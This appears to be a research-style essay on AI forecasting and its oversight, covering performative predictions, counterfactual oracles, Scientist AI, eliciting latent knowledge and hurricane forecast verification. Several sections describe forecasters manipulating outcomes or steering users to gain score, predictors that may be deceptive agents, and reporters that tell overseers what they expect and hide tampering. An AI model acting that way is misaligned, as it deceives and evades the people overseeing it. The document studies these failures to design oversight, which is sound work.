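The Defiant's *Stair AI releases World Cup Agent Arena reasoning results* tries to separate the quality of AI agents' forecasts from the quality of their bets. In a football betting contest, 68% of the agents would reportedly have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities. The figures come from the company that ran the contest, so they need independent confirmation. According to the report, 24% of the time agents also bet against the outcome their own reasoning most supported. This isn't always a mistake, because if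 an agent gives a team a 55% chance of winning and the odds imply 70%, betting against that team is the better bet.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied the problem in a simple maze, where OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. They used the model's internal activity to estimate what it believed about its situation, and its choices to estimate how much it valued each position. The gap is how much higher the expected value of the best move was, under those beliefs, than that of the move the model made. It averaged 0.467 when the model had to move at once and 0.268 after it had reasoned. In three cases they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still walked into it.

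The estimate of the gap is rough because the inferred values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after. Random guessing among the four directions would predict 25%. Some of the gap may therefore come from errors in those values.

*Instrumenting Failure* (2026) compared models' stated beliefs with their choices in games where players can't see everything. Where the models' choices depended on the state of the game, a Qwen model's choices fit its stated beliefs 19 percentage points more often than chance, and a Mistral model's 17 points more often. An OLMo model's choices fit slightly less often than chance. The models stated their beliefs only after choosing, in a separate query that did not show them the choice. Nobody tested whether asking for the belief first would make the two fit more often.

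## When the forecast changes the event

In the previous section, forecasts affected events through one manager's choice of plan, but a published forecast can influence thousands of people at once. If a newspaper's AI system gives a high chance of a run on a bank, worried readers may withdraw their money and help cause the run. Researchers call a forecast performative if publishing it changes the chance of the event it predicts.

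### Self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts

The bank-run forecast is self-fulfilling because it makes the predicted event more likely. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a lender that thinks an applicant may default. The lender charges that person a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

An epidemic warning is often self-defeating, because people who heed it take precautions. A forecast that a candidate is almost certain to win an election might defeat itself by keeping that candidate's supporters at home, or fulfil itself by discouraging the other side from voting. Self-defeating forecasts can also do harm. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* describes how predictions that pneumonia patients are at low risk can mislead the staff who decide which patients need care most urgently.

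When a forecast is performative, a match with the outcome is much weaker evidence that the forecast was good. If a forecast puts the chance of a bank run at 90% and the run happens, the forecast looks good, even if the chance would have been only 20% without its publication. A mismatch is also weaker evidence that the forecast was bad. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) notes that a disease forecast can look wrong in hindsight largely because people acted on it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask an AI system about future risks want self-defeating answers. An ordinary accuracy score would penalise the warnings that did the most good, because the harm they predicted was prevented.

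In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It uses a model to predict who will survive for six months, and treats only those with good prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours are less likely to survive that long. But these tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital stops treating the people it could have helped.

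Suppose that when everyone got radiotherapy, 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survived, as did 50% of those with fast-growing ones. If only the patients with fast-growing tumours stop getting treatment, their survival drops to 30%. Because more of them die, the gap between the groups doubles from 20 points to 40, and the model discriminates better than before.

A calibration check would detect this, because the model still predicts 50% survival for patients who now have a 30% chance. But a well-calibrated model is not necessarily useful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, in a simple setting, that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using it, it has not changed any outcomes and so was useless for choosing treatments.

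A prediction can also hide its errors without changing the outcome. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* includes cases where a prediction affects only how the outcome comes about. If doctors expect a patient to die and withdraw treatment, the patient's death seems to confirm the prediction. The patient might well have died even with treatment, but nobody can find out.

### How a proper score can reward a false forecast

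Suppose that when the newspaper publishes a probability q, the chance of a bank run becomes

0.1 + 0.8q

An honest forecast q has to be right after readers have reacted to it, so q must equal 0.1 + 0.8q. The only solution is 50%. Such a forecast is self-consistent, or in mathematical terms a fixed point.

| Published forecast | Chance of a run | Expected Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
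| 0% | 10% | 0.10 |
| 20% | 26% | 0.196 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 74% | 0.196 |
| 100% | 90% | 0.10 |

The honest forecast has the worst expected score. A forecaster scores much better by announcing that a run is certain. That forecast is false, since the bank still has a 10% chance of avoiding a run, but it frightens enough depositors to make the outcome predictable. Announcing 0% scores equally well, so the Brier score gives the forecaster no reason to avoid causing a run.

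The earlier proof that the Brier score rewards honesty assumed that the forecaster could affect only one part of its expected score, (q − p)². Here the forecaster can also reduce the other part, p(1 − p), by pushing p towards 0 or 1. The log score has the same weakness. The forecasts that score best under it are about 4% and 96%, and publishing 96% makes the chance of a run about 87%.

How far a forecaster should shade a forecast to get the best expected score depends on how strongly people react to it. Suppose the chance of a run were 0.24 + 0.2q, where q is the forecast. The honest forecast would be 30%, but the one with the best expected Brier score would be about 23%. Giving that forecast would leave the true chance at about 29% and improve the expected score by only 0.003. But if each extra point in the forecast raises the chance by more than half a point, the best-scoring forecast is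 always 0% or 100%.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that, for any strictly proper score, people could react to forecasts in ways that make some dishonest forecast score better than the only honest one. They also simulated 948 cases with five possible outcomes, using a score equivalent to the Brier score. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities averaged 0.10.

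For yes-or-no questions, if there is a known limit on how strongly people react to a forecast, a designer can build a proper score that brings the best report as close to an honest one as they like. But such a score rewards accuracy much more at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine an expert who would earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. An AI system trained on such a score might learn very little about events whose probability is near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that with three possible outcomes, no proper score can make the gap between the best report and an honest one arbitrarily small.

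*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) also finds that proper scores can reward manipulation. It builds a simple class of scoring rules that avoids this in a model of yes-or-no forecasts.

### Stable forecasts

A developer can also stop rewarding the forecaster for its influence. Perdomo and colleagues distinguish optimal forecasts, which score best once people have reacted, from stable ones, which no other forecast would beat on the outcomes that followed the stable forecast. In the bank-run example, 0% and 100% are optimal and 50% is stable.

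Regular retraining can lead to the stable forecast. If the newspaper publishes 20% for many similar banks, 26% of them suffer runs. If it then publishes 26%, the rate rises to 30.8%. Each round moves the forecast a fifth of the remaining distance to 50%. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles in this way if people do not react too sharply and the scoring formula has a suitable shape, but otherwise it may never settle.

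A stable forecast is honest but can still be bad. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that retraining can converge on the worst-scoring forecast, as it does here. In their own bank-run example, Oesterheld and colleagues use a more complicated reaction that makes three forecasts self-consistent: 10%, 60% and 90%. Under their formula, retraining that starts below 60% ends at 10%, and retraining that starts above 60% ends at 90%. Both results are honest and have an expected Brier score of 0.09, but a run is nine times as likely at 90% as at 10%, so the bank's survival could depend on the first forecast the newspaper publishes.

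Long before AI, economists argued about whether honest public forecasts are possible. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the argument to 1928, when Oskar Morgenstern claimed that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because the public's reaction can falsify them. In 1954, Simon and, separately, Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a forecast can stay accurate after the public reacts to it, when that reaction does not jump as the forecast changes.

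When people's response to a forecast changes suddenly at some threshold, there can be no correct forecast to give. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025), Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij imagine officials who order social distancing if the forecast chance of a Covid wave is above 50%. Distancing always prevents the wave, and without it the wave always comes. The chance of a wave is therefore 0% after any forecast above 50% and 100% after any other forecast, so no forecast matches the actual chance.

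Perdomo proves that a forecaster can still achieve a form of calibration by choosing its forecasts partly at random, but that such forecasts may be worthless. For example, it could publish 49% half the time and 51% the other half. A wave would come half the time, which matches the average forecast, but it would come every time the forecast was 49% and never when it was 51%.

### Forecasts that nobody reads

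Keeping a forecast private until the event is over prevents it from influencing the event (see the section on training), but then nobody can use it. A less drastic option is to forecast only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a Covid project that did this because new health measures would hardly affect the number of cases in so short a time. For the same reason, such forecasts come too late for anyone to prevent most of the predicted cases.

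An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) propose hiding only a random few of the oracle's answers, a design they call a counterfactual oracle.

1. Someone asks a question whose answer a program can check later, such as how much profit a company will make.
2. The oracle answers, and a random draw decides whether anyone will see the answer.
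3. Usually people see it. The oracle then gets no reward, whatever happens.
4. Occasionally nobody sees it. A program waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper score.

The oracle can earn a reward only when nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by influencing readers. Its best answer is what would happen if nobody read the answer. Suppose the chance of a bank run is 20% when the newspaper publishes nothing. The oracle answers 20%, but publishing that number raises the chance to 26%, so readers get a slightly wrong forecast.

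Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the error that arises when a forecast changes the outcome, using 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 and people read a forecast of 6, it earned 7.8 instead. A small neural network learned to predict profits almost perfectly when nobody read its forecasts, but its errors never disappeared when people did read them.

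This error is an advantage for warnings, because officials want to know what will happen if the warning does not reach them. However, the draw will sometimes hide a warning that could have saved lives, and officials must not then ask a second oracle the same question. If they did, the first oracle's answer might assume that they would read the second one's. The oracle also learns only from hidden answers. If the draw hides one answer in a hundred, collecting 10,000 scored forecasts takes a million questions.

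Hiding some forecasts at random also lets a tester measure how much publication changes outcomes, by comparing published cases with hidden ones. If publication raised the rate of an event from 20% to 26%, the tester would need about 770 independent cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. A lender could collect that many loans, but a newspaper reporting on threatened banks would not find enough of them.

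In their other design, Armstrong and O'Rourke let people read every answer but restrict the oracle to a short list of safe answers, such as yes and no. This limits its power to persuade people with long messages. The restriction doesn't help much with bank runs, because a single number can cause the damage.

### Conditional forecasts and rival forecasters

A forecaster can solve the Covid puzzle by making a separate forecast for each response, predicting a wave without distancing and no wave with it. Both forecasts remain correct whatever officials decide. Boeken and colleagues compare this to climate projections that give a future temperature for each level of pollution.

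Making a forecast conditional on the response works only if it affects the event through that response alone, so the responses have to be specific. Hudson gives the example of a professor who asks how good lunch would be at each nearby restaurant. Naming the restaurant isn't specific enough, because the forecast can still influence what the professor orders there. The forecaster may also misreport one of the conditional forecasts to steer the choice, as in the previous section.

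The zero-sum scores from Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* can also help when a forecast changes the event. Under these scores, one forecaster's gain is the other's loss. Making an event more predictable improves both forecasters' ordinary scores, so it doesn't by itself give either an advantage.

The same idea can work for the bank run. Suppose readers react to the average of two published forecasts, and one forecaster says 100% while the other honestly says 50%. The average is 75%, which makes the chance of a run 70%. The expected Brier scores are 0.30 for the exaggerator and 0.25 for the honest forecaster, so the exaggerator loses. With this reaction, 50% is the best report whatever the rival says. But if readers react only to the more alarming forecast, the chance of a run rises to 90%, and the exaggerator wins with an expected score of 0.10 against the honest forecaster's 0.25.

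Hudson's proofs avoid this difficulty because they concern conditional forecasts, which can change which action people take but not what follows from that action. They also assume that both forecasters know the true probabilities. Hudson proves that among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules can keep forecasters honest about the best action while the user always takes that action.

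Hudson also trained small models in a simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. With ordinary scores, the models learned to steer the user towards predictable actions. They became more accurate about the actions the user took but less accurate about the others, and the user's gains soon levelled off. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and the user's gains both kept rising. Zero-sum training also removed steering that a model had already learned. But the training method deliberately rewarded the models for their effect on the user's choice, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training would produce steering.

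Another possibility is to use a market with many traders. Oesterheld and colleagues show that if each trader has only a small effect on the price, the price ends up close to a self-consistent forecast. A market with one dominant AI trader would lose this protection.

### Evidence from markets

Researchers have shown the danger of AI forecasts that influence what they predict mainly in theory and in small experiments. Market events in 2026 show that a story about the future can move prices, but they are not examples of an AI system's forecast causing what it predicted.

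The clearest case began on February 22, 2026, when the firm Citrini Research published an essay written as a memo from June 2028, in which AI has pushed unemployment above 10% and share prices have crashed. The next day, IBM's shares fell 13%, their worst day since 2000 (Small, 2026, *The Dow Dropped 800 Points. Was a Viral AI Report to Blame?*). A large fund of software shares lost 5% in one session (Gouws, 2026, *Technology is rain*), but it soon began to recover and had risen by over 10% by mid-March.

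People, not an AI, wrote the essay and presented it as a scenario rather than a forecast. According to PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Debate Roils Markets and Refocuses Risk*, one of its authors said they published it to prevent such a crisis. It is also unclear how much of the fall the essay caused. Small notes that uncertainty about trade policy played a part, and Reuters' *Skittish investors spooked as dystopian AI outlooks go viral* (2026) describes a longer decline that had left US software shares down 24% since the start of the year.

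*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined share prices around news about what AI agents can do. Around February 24, share prices fell most at companies whose revenue AI most directly threatened. But unusual trading volume was almost as high in the comparison group (0.70 on a log scale) as among companies that sell services (0.73), so much of the extra trading may have had other causes. The study was exploratory and measured reactions to news about AI, not to forecasts by AI.

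There is better evidence that AI affects markets through trading. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews research on investors who use AI tools, including a finding that AI-assisted trading makes prices more informative in the long run. This benefit does not depend on self-fulfilling forecasts.

A self-fulfilling forecast could still arise if many traders relied on the same model. *AI Trading* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that misreads a certain kind of earnings report while thousands of trading systems act on its signal at once. If they all bought, the price would rise, and the model's mistaken forecast of a rise would look correct. The paper presents this as a risk and reports no actual case. Its precedent, which did not involve language models, is August 2007, when funds with similar strategies cut their positions together and destabilised markets.

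## Designing and overseeing systems that predict

A forecaster has a reason to mislead people when it gains from how they act on its forecast. The adviser that steered a manufacturer towards a doomed plan had such a reason, and so did the forecaster that scored best by announcing a bank run. Some AI researchers want to remove that reason by building systems that only predict and have no stake in what happens next.

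### The case for systems that only predict

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a design called Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part generates theories that explain the data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. They argue that training AI agents to pursue goals can also teach them to deceive people and protect themselves, because both help with almost any goal. A system that only explains and predicts could still help scientists and check the actions that AI agents propose.

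A system that only makes forecasts should be easier to oversee than an agent. People who disagree about values can still score its forecasts against the same events. A wrong forecast also does no damage until someone acts on it, whereas an agent may cancel a contract before anyone reads its log.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned the proposal into a formal argument. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, presents the design in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), as a way to avoid systems that become goal-directed without their designers intending it. The design differs from an ordinary language model in how it treats text, learns and releases answers.

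Most training text is recorded as a statement of who said what. A claim that the Earth accelerates upwards becomes "the Flat Earth Society wrote this in 2025", and the system separately estimates whether the claim is true. This should teach the system to explain people's goals and lies rather than imitate them. Training uses a fixed set of data and never rewards the system for what happened after people read its answers.

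Separate code, which people can inspect, releases or withholds each of the predictor's answers. It uses the predictor's estimates of how likely a specified harm is if the answer is released and if it is not, and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log odds of harm by a set limit or more. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.1% without the answer and 0.2% with it. The log odds rise by about 0.69, so the code would withhold the answer if the limit were 0.5. The same check could apply to actions an agent proposes. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of installing a software patch, and argues that the predictor still needs independent verification and operational controls.

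Risks that are each small enough to pass this check can add up. If a hundred answers each raised the log odds of harm by 0.05 and the effects accumulated, the chance of harm would grow from 0.1% to about 13%. The 2026 paper acknowledges this problem and leaves it to designers to establish that the total risk is acceptable.

### How strong is the safety argument?

Training might still produce a dangerous predictor by accident, one that understates a harm often enough to let it through the check. The paper's main theorem sorts all possible predictors into groups with similar training scores and shows that

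P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the risk would be at most one in ten thousand. In practice, nobody can calculate either number directly, so the theorem describes what would have to be true for the system to be safe.

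Bengio and colleagues use the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's messages to show why R might be tiny. To let the chatbot seriously harm 100 users through 100 risky messages each, the predictor would have to wrongly approve 10,000 messages. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

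However, a single blind spot could cause all 10,000 mistakes. If 1% of predictors failed to recognise slow manipulation, R could be close to 1%. The theorem does not assume independence, but the argument that R is tiny depends on dangerous errors needing a lot of coordination. Different current language models often make the same mistakes, which is a reason to doubt that errors are so unrelated.

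The argument also does not cover misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that developers build on top of the predictor. It includes requirements for what labelling the training text must achieve, but no finished method for meeting them.

### When people act on the answers

An adviser can change the world through the people who follow its advice. If someone asks a predictor what code would make a robot tidy a warehouse, then installs the code it returns, the predictor's output controls the robot. A commenter on a forum summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* similarly objected that a system that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone uses its ratings to choose moves, even though nothing inside it has changed.

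The best reply is that a predictor's outputs don't have to be selected for their effects. LawZero lists affordances (ways to act) and goal-directedness among the pillars of agency. People who follow a predictor's advice give it a way to act but not a goal.

A tester could tell a system that the manufacturer has reversed its rule and will now leave its old supplier only if the forecast chance of bankruptcy is low. A system trained to bring about a switch would lower its forecast. A pure predictor would still forecast 30%, as long as the switch would not affect the old supplier's survival. However, an unchanged forecast would be weak evidence that the system is a pure predictor if it could recognise the test.

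Another commenter in the forum discussion treats agency as a matter of degree. Training a capable system on a company's share price, with constant feedback over several years, would almost certainly produce a powerful agent. Training it on a score that depends directly on its output, rather than on what the output causes, is much less likely to do so. This seems a better way to think about the risk than drawing a sharp line between predictors and agents. Most current forecasting systems fall somewhere in between, since developers often build them from models also trained to complete tasks.

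Some choices remain even with an honest predictor. In the bank-run example, 10%, 60% and 90% were all self-consistent forecasts, so somebody had to decide which to publish. In the 2026 design, the inspectable code selects the forecast, and it could select 10% because that is the least harmful.

Users can also supply the missing goal. Bengio and colleagues admit that someone could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do to achieve a goal and reporting the result of each step. The predictor's honesty is not enough to prevent this, and they propose technical, security and legal safeguards.

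A user might instead ask the predictor what a brilliant researcher would write. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) examines this way of getting plans for reducing the dangers of AI. The "predictor" might really be a deceptive agent. Even an accurate prediction could be dangerous, and this risk grows as users ask for more impressive, and therefore less likely, text.

Suppose the predictor gives a 1% chance that a hostile superhuman AI already exists, and a brilliant paper is 50 times as likely to appear if one exists as if none does. If the user specifies that the paper exists, the chance of a hostile AI rises to about 34%. An honest prediction of the paper might then be what that AI would write.

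A less capable predictor poses a different problem. To predict an expert's plan, it may have to work out the expert's goal and then plan towards it. If it plans well but misunderstands the goal, it could produce a competent plan for the wrong purpose.

### Predicting the judge instead of the truth

Scoring works best when forecasts can be compared with what happened, but sometimes a person's belief about the outcome has to be used instead. Suppose the manufacturer trains a system to forecast which batches of parts are faulty, using an inspector's verdicts as the answers. Of 1,000 batches, 100 have faults the inspector can see and 20 have hidden cracks the inspector misses.

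A system that correctly predicts which batches are faulty gives 100% to all 120 faulty batches and 0% to the rest. Its Brier score is 0.02, because the records list the 20 cracked batches as sound. A system that predicts the inspector's verdict gives those 20 batches 0% and gets a perfect score of 0. Training would favour the second system, and its calibration would look perfect too. The system only has to predict the recorded answers accurately, whereas the grader-pleasing described in the section on training requires a system to aim for rewards.

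In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) show that the problem can persist even if the judge never makes a mistake during training. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond from a thief. A predictor forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a search program picks the sequence whose predicted video looks best to people. Some sequences stop the thief. Others let the thief leave a fake diamond or tamper with the camera, but the video looks just as good.

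To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its internal calculations. Christiano and colleagues therefore consider training an extra component, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, and at least two kinds of reporter would get all of those right:

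- A direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into an answer.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video.

Both have the same training score, so the score gives no reason to expect the honest one. They differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when people most need an honest answer.

More cameras might help for a while, but the search program would then be looking for plans that fool all of them. Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because a human simulator gives the same reassuring answer whenever the video looks fine. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a reporter that defeats this proposal. It uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose among the explanations a person would find possible, so its answers vary without revealing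 what really happened.

Scientist AI addresses the problem by distinguishing "the inspector said the batch was sound" from "the batch was sound". It also has to give the reasons for its more careful answers as statements in ordinary language, and training penalises inconsistent probabilities. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to favour the true explanation because one fact, such as a crack, can account for many different observations. This is plausible when enough of those observations reach the training data, but they treat it as an assumption that needs testing. They say the problem is "not fully resolved", partly because some of what a system has learned may never appear in words.

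The manufacturer could more easily cut open parts from randomly chosen batches. Testing 100 of the 1,000 batches would give it about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 20 cracked ones. There may be no equivalent test for the diamond, or for whether a long-term plan is safe.

### What 300 forecasts without an error show

Before a reviewer can report that 300 randomly chosen forecasts contain no serious errors, they have to define "serious error", because even good 90% forecasts turn out wrong one time in ten. A serious error might be a forecast based on the wrong company, or a probability below 1% for an event that a careful reader of the same evidence would have thought likely.

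If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in 300 independent forecasts is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

The reviewer can rule out serious error rates much above 1% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1%. A system that makes 10,000 forecasts a week could therefore still make about 100 serious errors in that time. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 forecasts with no serious errors.

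Forecasts that share causes provide less evidence than independent ones. If the average correlation between their errors is only 0.01, then by the formula used earlier for AI judges, 300 forecasts provide as much evidence as about 75 independent ones, which raises the limit to roughly 4%.

The calculation also applies only to the kinds of question in the sample. If all 300 forecasts were about European suppliers in a year of steady growth, they don't show how accurate the system would be about suppliers in a war zone, and checking 3,000 more of the same kind wouldn't help.

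### How the National Hurricane Center checks its forecasts

The US National Hurricane Center offers a working example of oversight. Every six hours, it forecasts the position and wind speed of each tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific up to five days ahead. After the season, it compares these forecasts with a careful reconstruction of each storm. It evaluates the original forecast even if new information led it to issue a special advisory between the regular ones.

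The baseline is a simple model that uses past storms and the current storm's motion but not the current state of the atmosphere. The center reports a skill score, the percentage by which a forecast's average error is smaller than the baseline's.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives an average error of 53.4 nautical miles for official two-day track forecasts in the 2025 Atlantic season. The baseline's error was 190.6 nautical miles, so the official forecasts had a skill of 72%, meaning their error was 72% smaller than the baseline's. Comparing forecasts with a baseline adjusts for seasons in which storms are unusually easy or hard to predict.

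In 2025 the center used AI weather models in its live forecasting for the first time. According to the National Weather Service, it tested them with outside partners before using any for operational decisions. Forecasters then used the models as guidance and continued to issue the official forecast themselves. Each row of the table compares average errors on the same forecasts (lower is better).

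| Forecast | Official forecast | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic position, 2 days ahead | 49.2 nautical miles | 41.4 nautical miles |
| Atlantic position, 5 days ahead | 168.5 nautical miles | 173.1 nautical miles |
| Eastern Pacific position, 5 days ahead | 111.9 nautical miles | 87.3 nautical miles |
| Atlantic wind speed, 2 days ahead | 13.1 knots | 12.3 knots |
| Eastern Pacific wind speed, 2 days ahead | 10.3 knots | 11.5 knots |

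DeepMind's lead on two-day Atlantic tracks came in a year when human forecasters also did well. Official track forecasts had set accuracy records at every range in 2024 (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025, *Forecast Verification Report*), and those for 2025 still beat the previous five-year average. DeepMind's lead was measured on 135 forecasts, but they came from only about eleven storms. The next season provided better evidence. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (Local 10, September 2026) reported that DeepMind's tracks had so far been more accurate than the official ones in both oceans.

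Human control therefore made those forecasts less accurate. Although the forecasters could consult DeepMind's model, their two-day Atlantic track errors were 19% larger than the model's. They did better in other areas. Over three years, for example, official forecasts caught more cases of rapid strengthening than the models in the comparison. Because the center scores people and models on the same storms, it can see where human changes improve a forecast and where they make it worse.

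The center also publishes its failures, including that it missed its 2025 targets for both two-day track and two-day wind-speed errors in the Atlantic. It reports that a few very bad forecasts inflate its average track errors. It draws the "cone" on its public maps using circles sized to contain two thirds of its errors from the previous five years.

Hurricane forecasts are unusually easy to evaluate. The outcomes are known within days, there are hundreds of forecasts a year, and a forecast doesn't affect the storm. Forecasts of supplier bankruptcies have none of these advantages, so a company would need stricter rules to get equally good evidence.

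### Rules for overseeing a forecasting system

The developer should store all its forecasts somewhere it can't edit them, each with the time, the exact question, the rationale and the system version. A stored forecast can't benefit from later information, whereas many backtests do. Keeping every forecast also prevents the developer from showing only the successful ones, a concern with the trading results in the section on comparisons. When the developer changes the model, the old model's record is only indirect evidence about the new model.

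Someone other than the developer should choose the questions. Developers can prepare for a familiar benchmark, and forecasters can protect an average score by skipping questions where their forecast would be near 50%. The hurricane center avoids both problems because it has to forecast every storm. The manufacturer could require a forecast for every supplier above a certain size, even those that seem too dull or difficult to ask about.

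After the system has made its forecasts, a reviewer should then pick some at random to check closely. The reviewer reads the rationale for each one and confirms its resolution. If that resolution rests on a person's verdict, the reviewer also runs a better test, such as cutting open the parts. Rare but costly cases need their own sample. If only 2% of suppliers are irreplaceable, a random sample of 300 would include about six of them. When publishing a forecast could change the outcome, the manufacturer can also keep a few such forecasts, chosen at random, private until they resolve.

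The system should come with a stated range of valid use, based on the questions it has been scored on. A general claim of accuracy isn't enough. In 2025, for example, DeepMind's model beat the official forecast on storm tracks in the eastern Pacific but not on wind speeds there. A former official of the center told Michigan Public (2025) that such models rely on patterns in historical records and don't use any physics. That is a reason to take extra care with storms unlike any in those records. For the manufacturer, the stated range might be "bankruptcies of European suppliers within one year, tested on 400 cases with no recession". Outside that range the system could return no forecast, but someone must decide what happens then, because the absence of a warning can also do harm.

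Finally, the manufacturer should separate forecasting from choosing. The system that estimates the chance of bankruptcy should not place the orders. Its score should not depend only on the plans that people adopt, since that gave the adviser in the two-plan example a reason to recommend a plan that would fail. The managers should decide how much a halt in production would cost and set the threshold for switching. If they approve every recommendation without reading it, the system is in effect making the choice. If they think the forecast is wrong, they should record their own number beside it so that a reviewer can score both.
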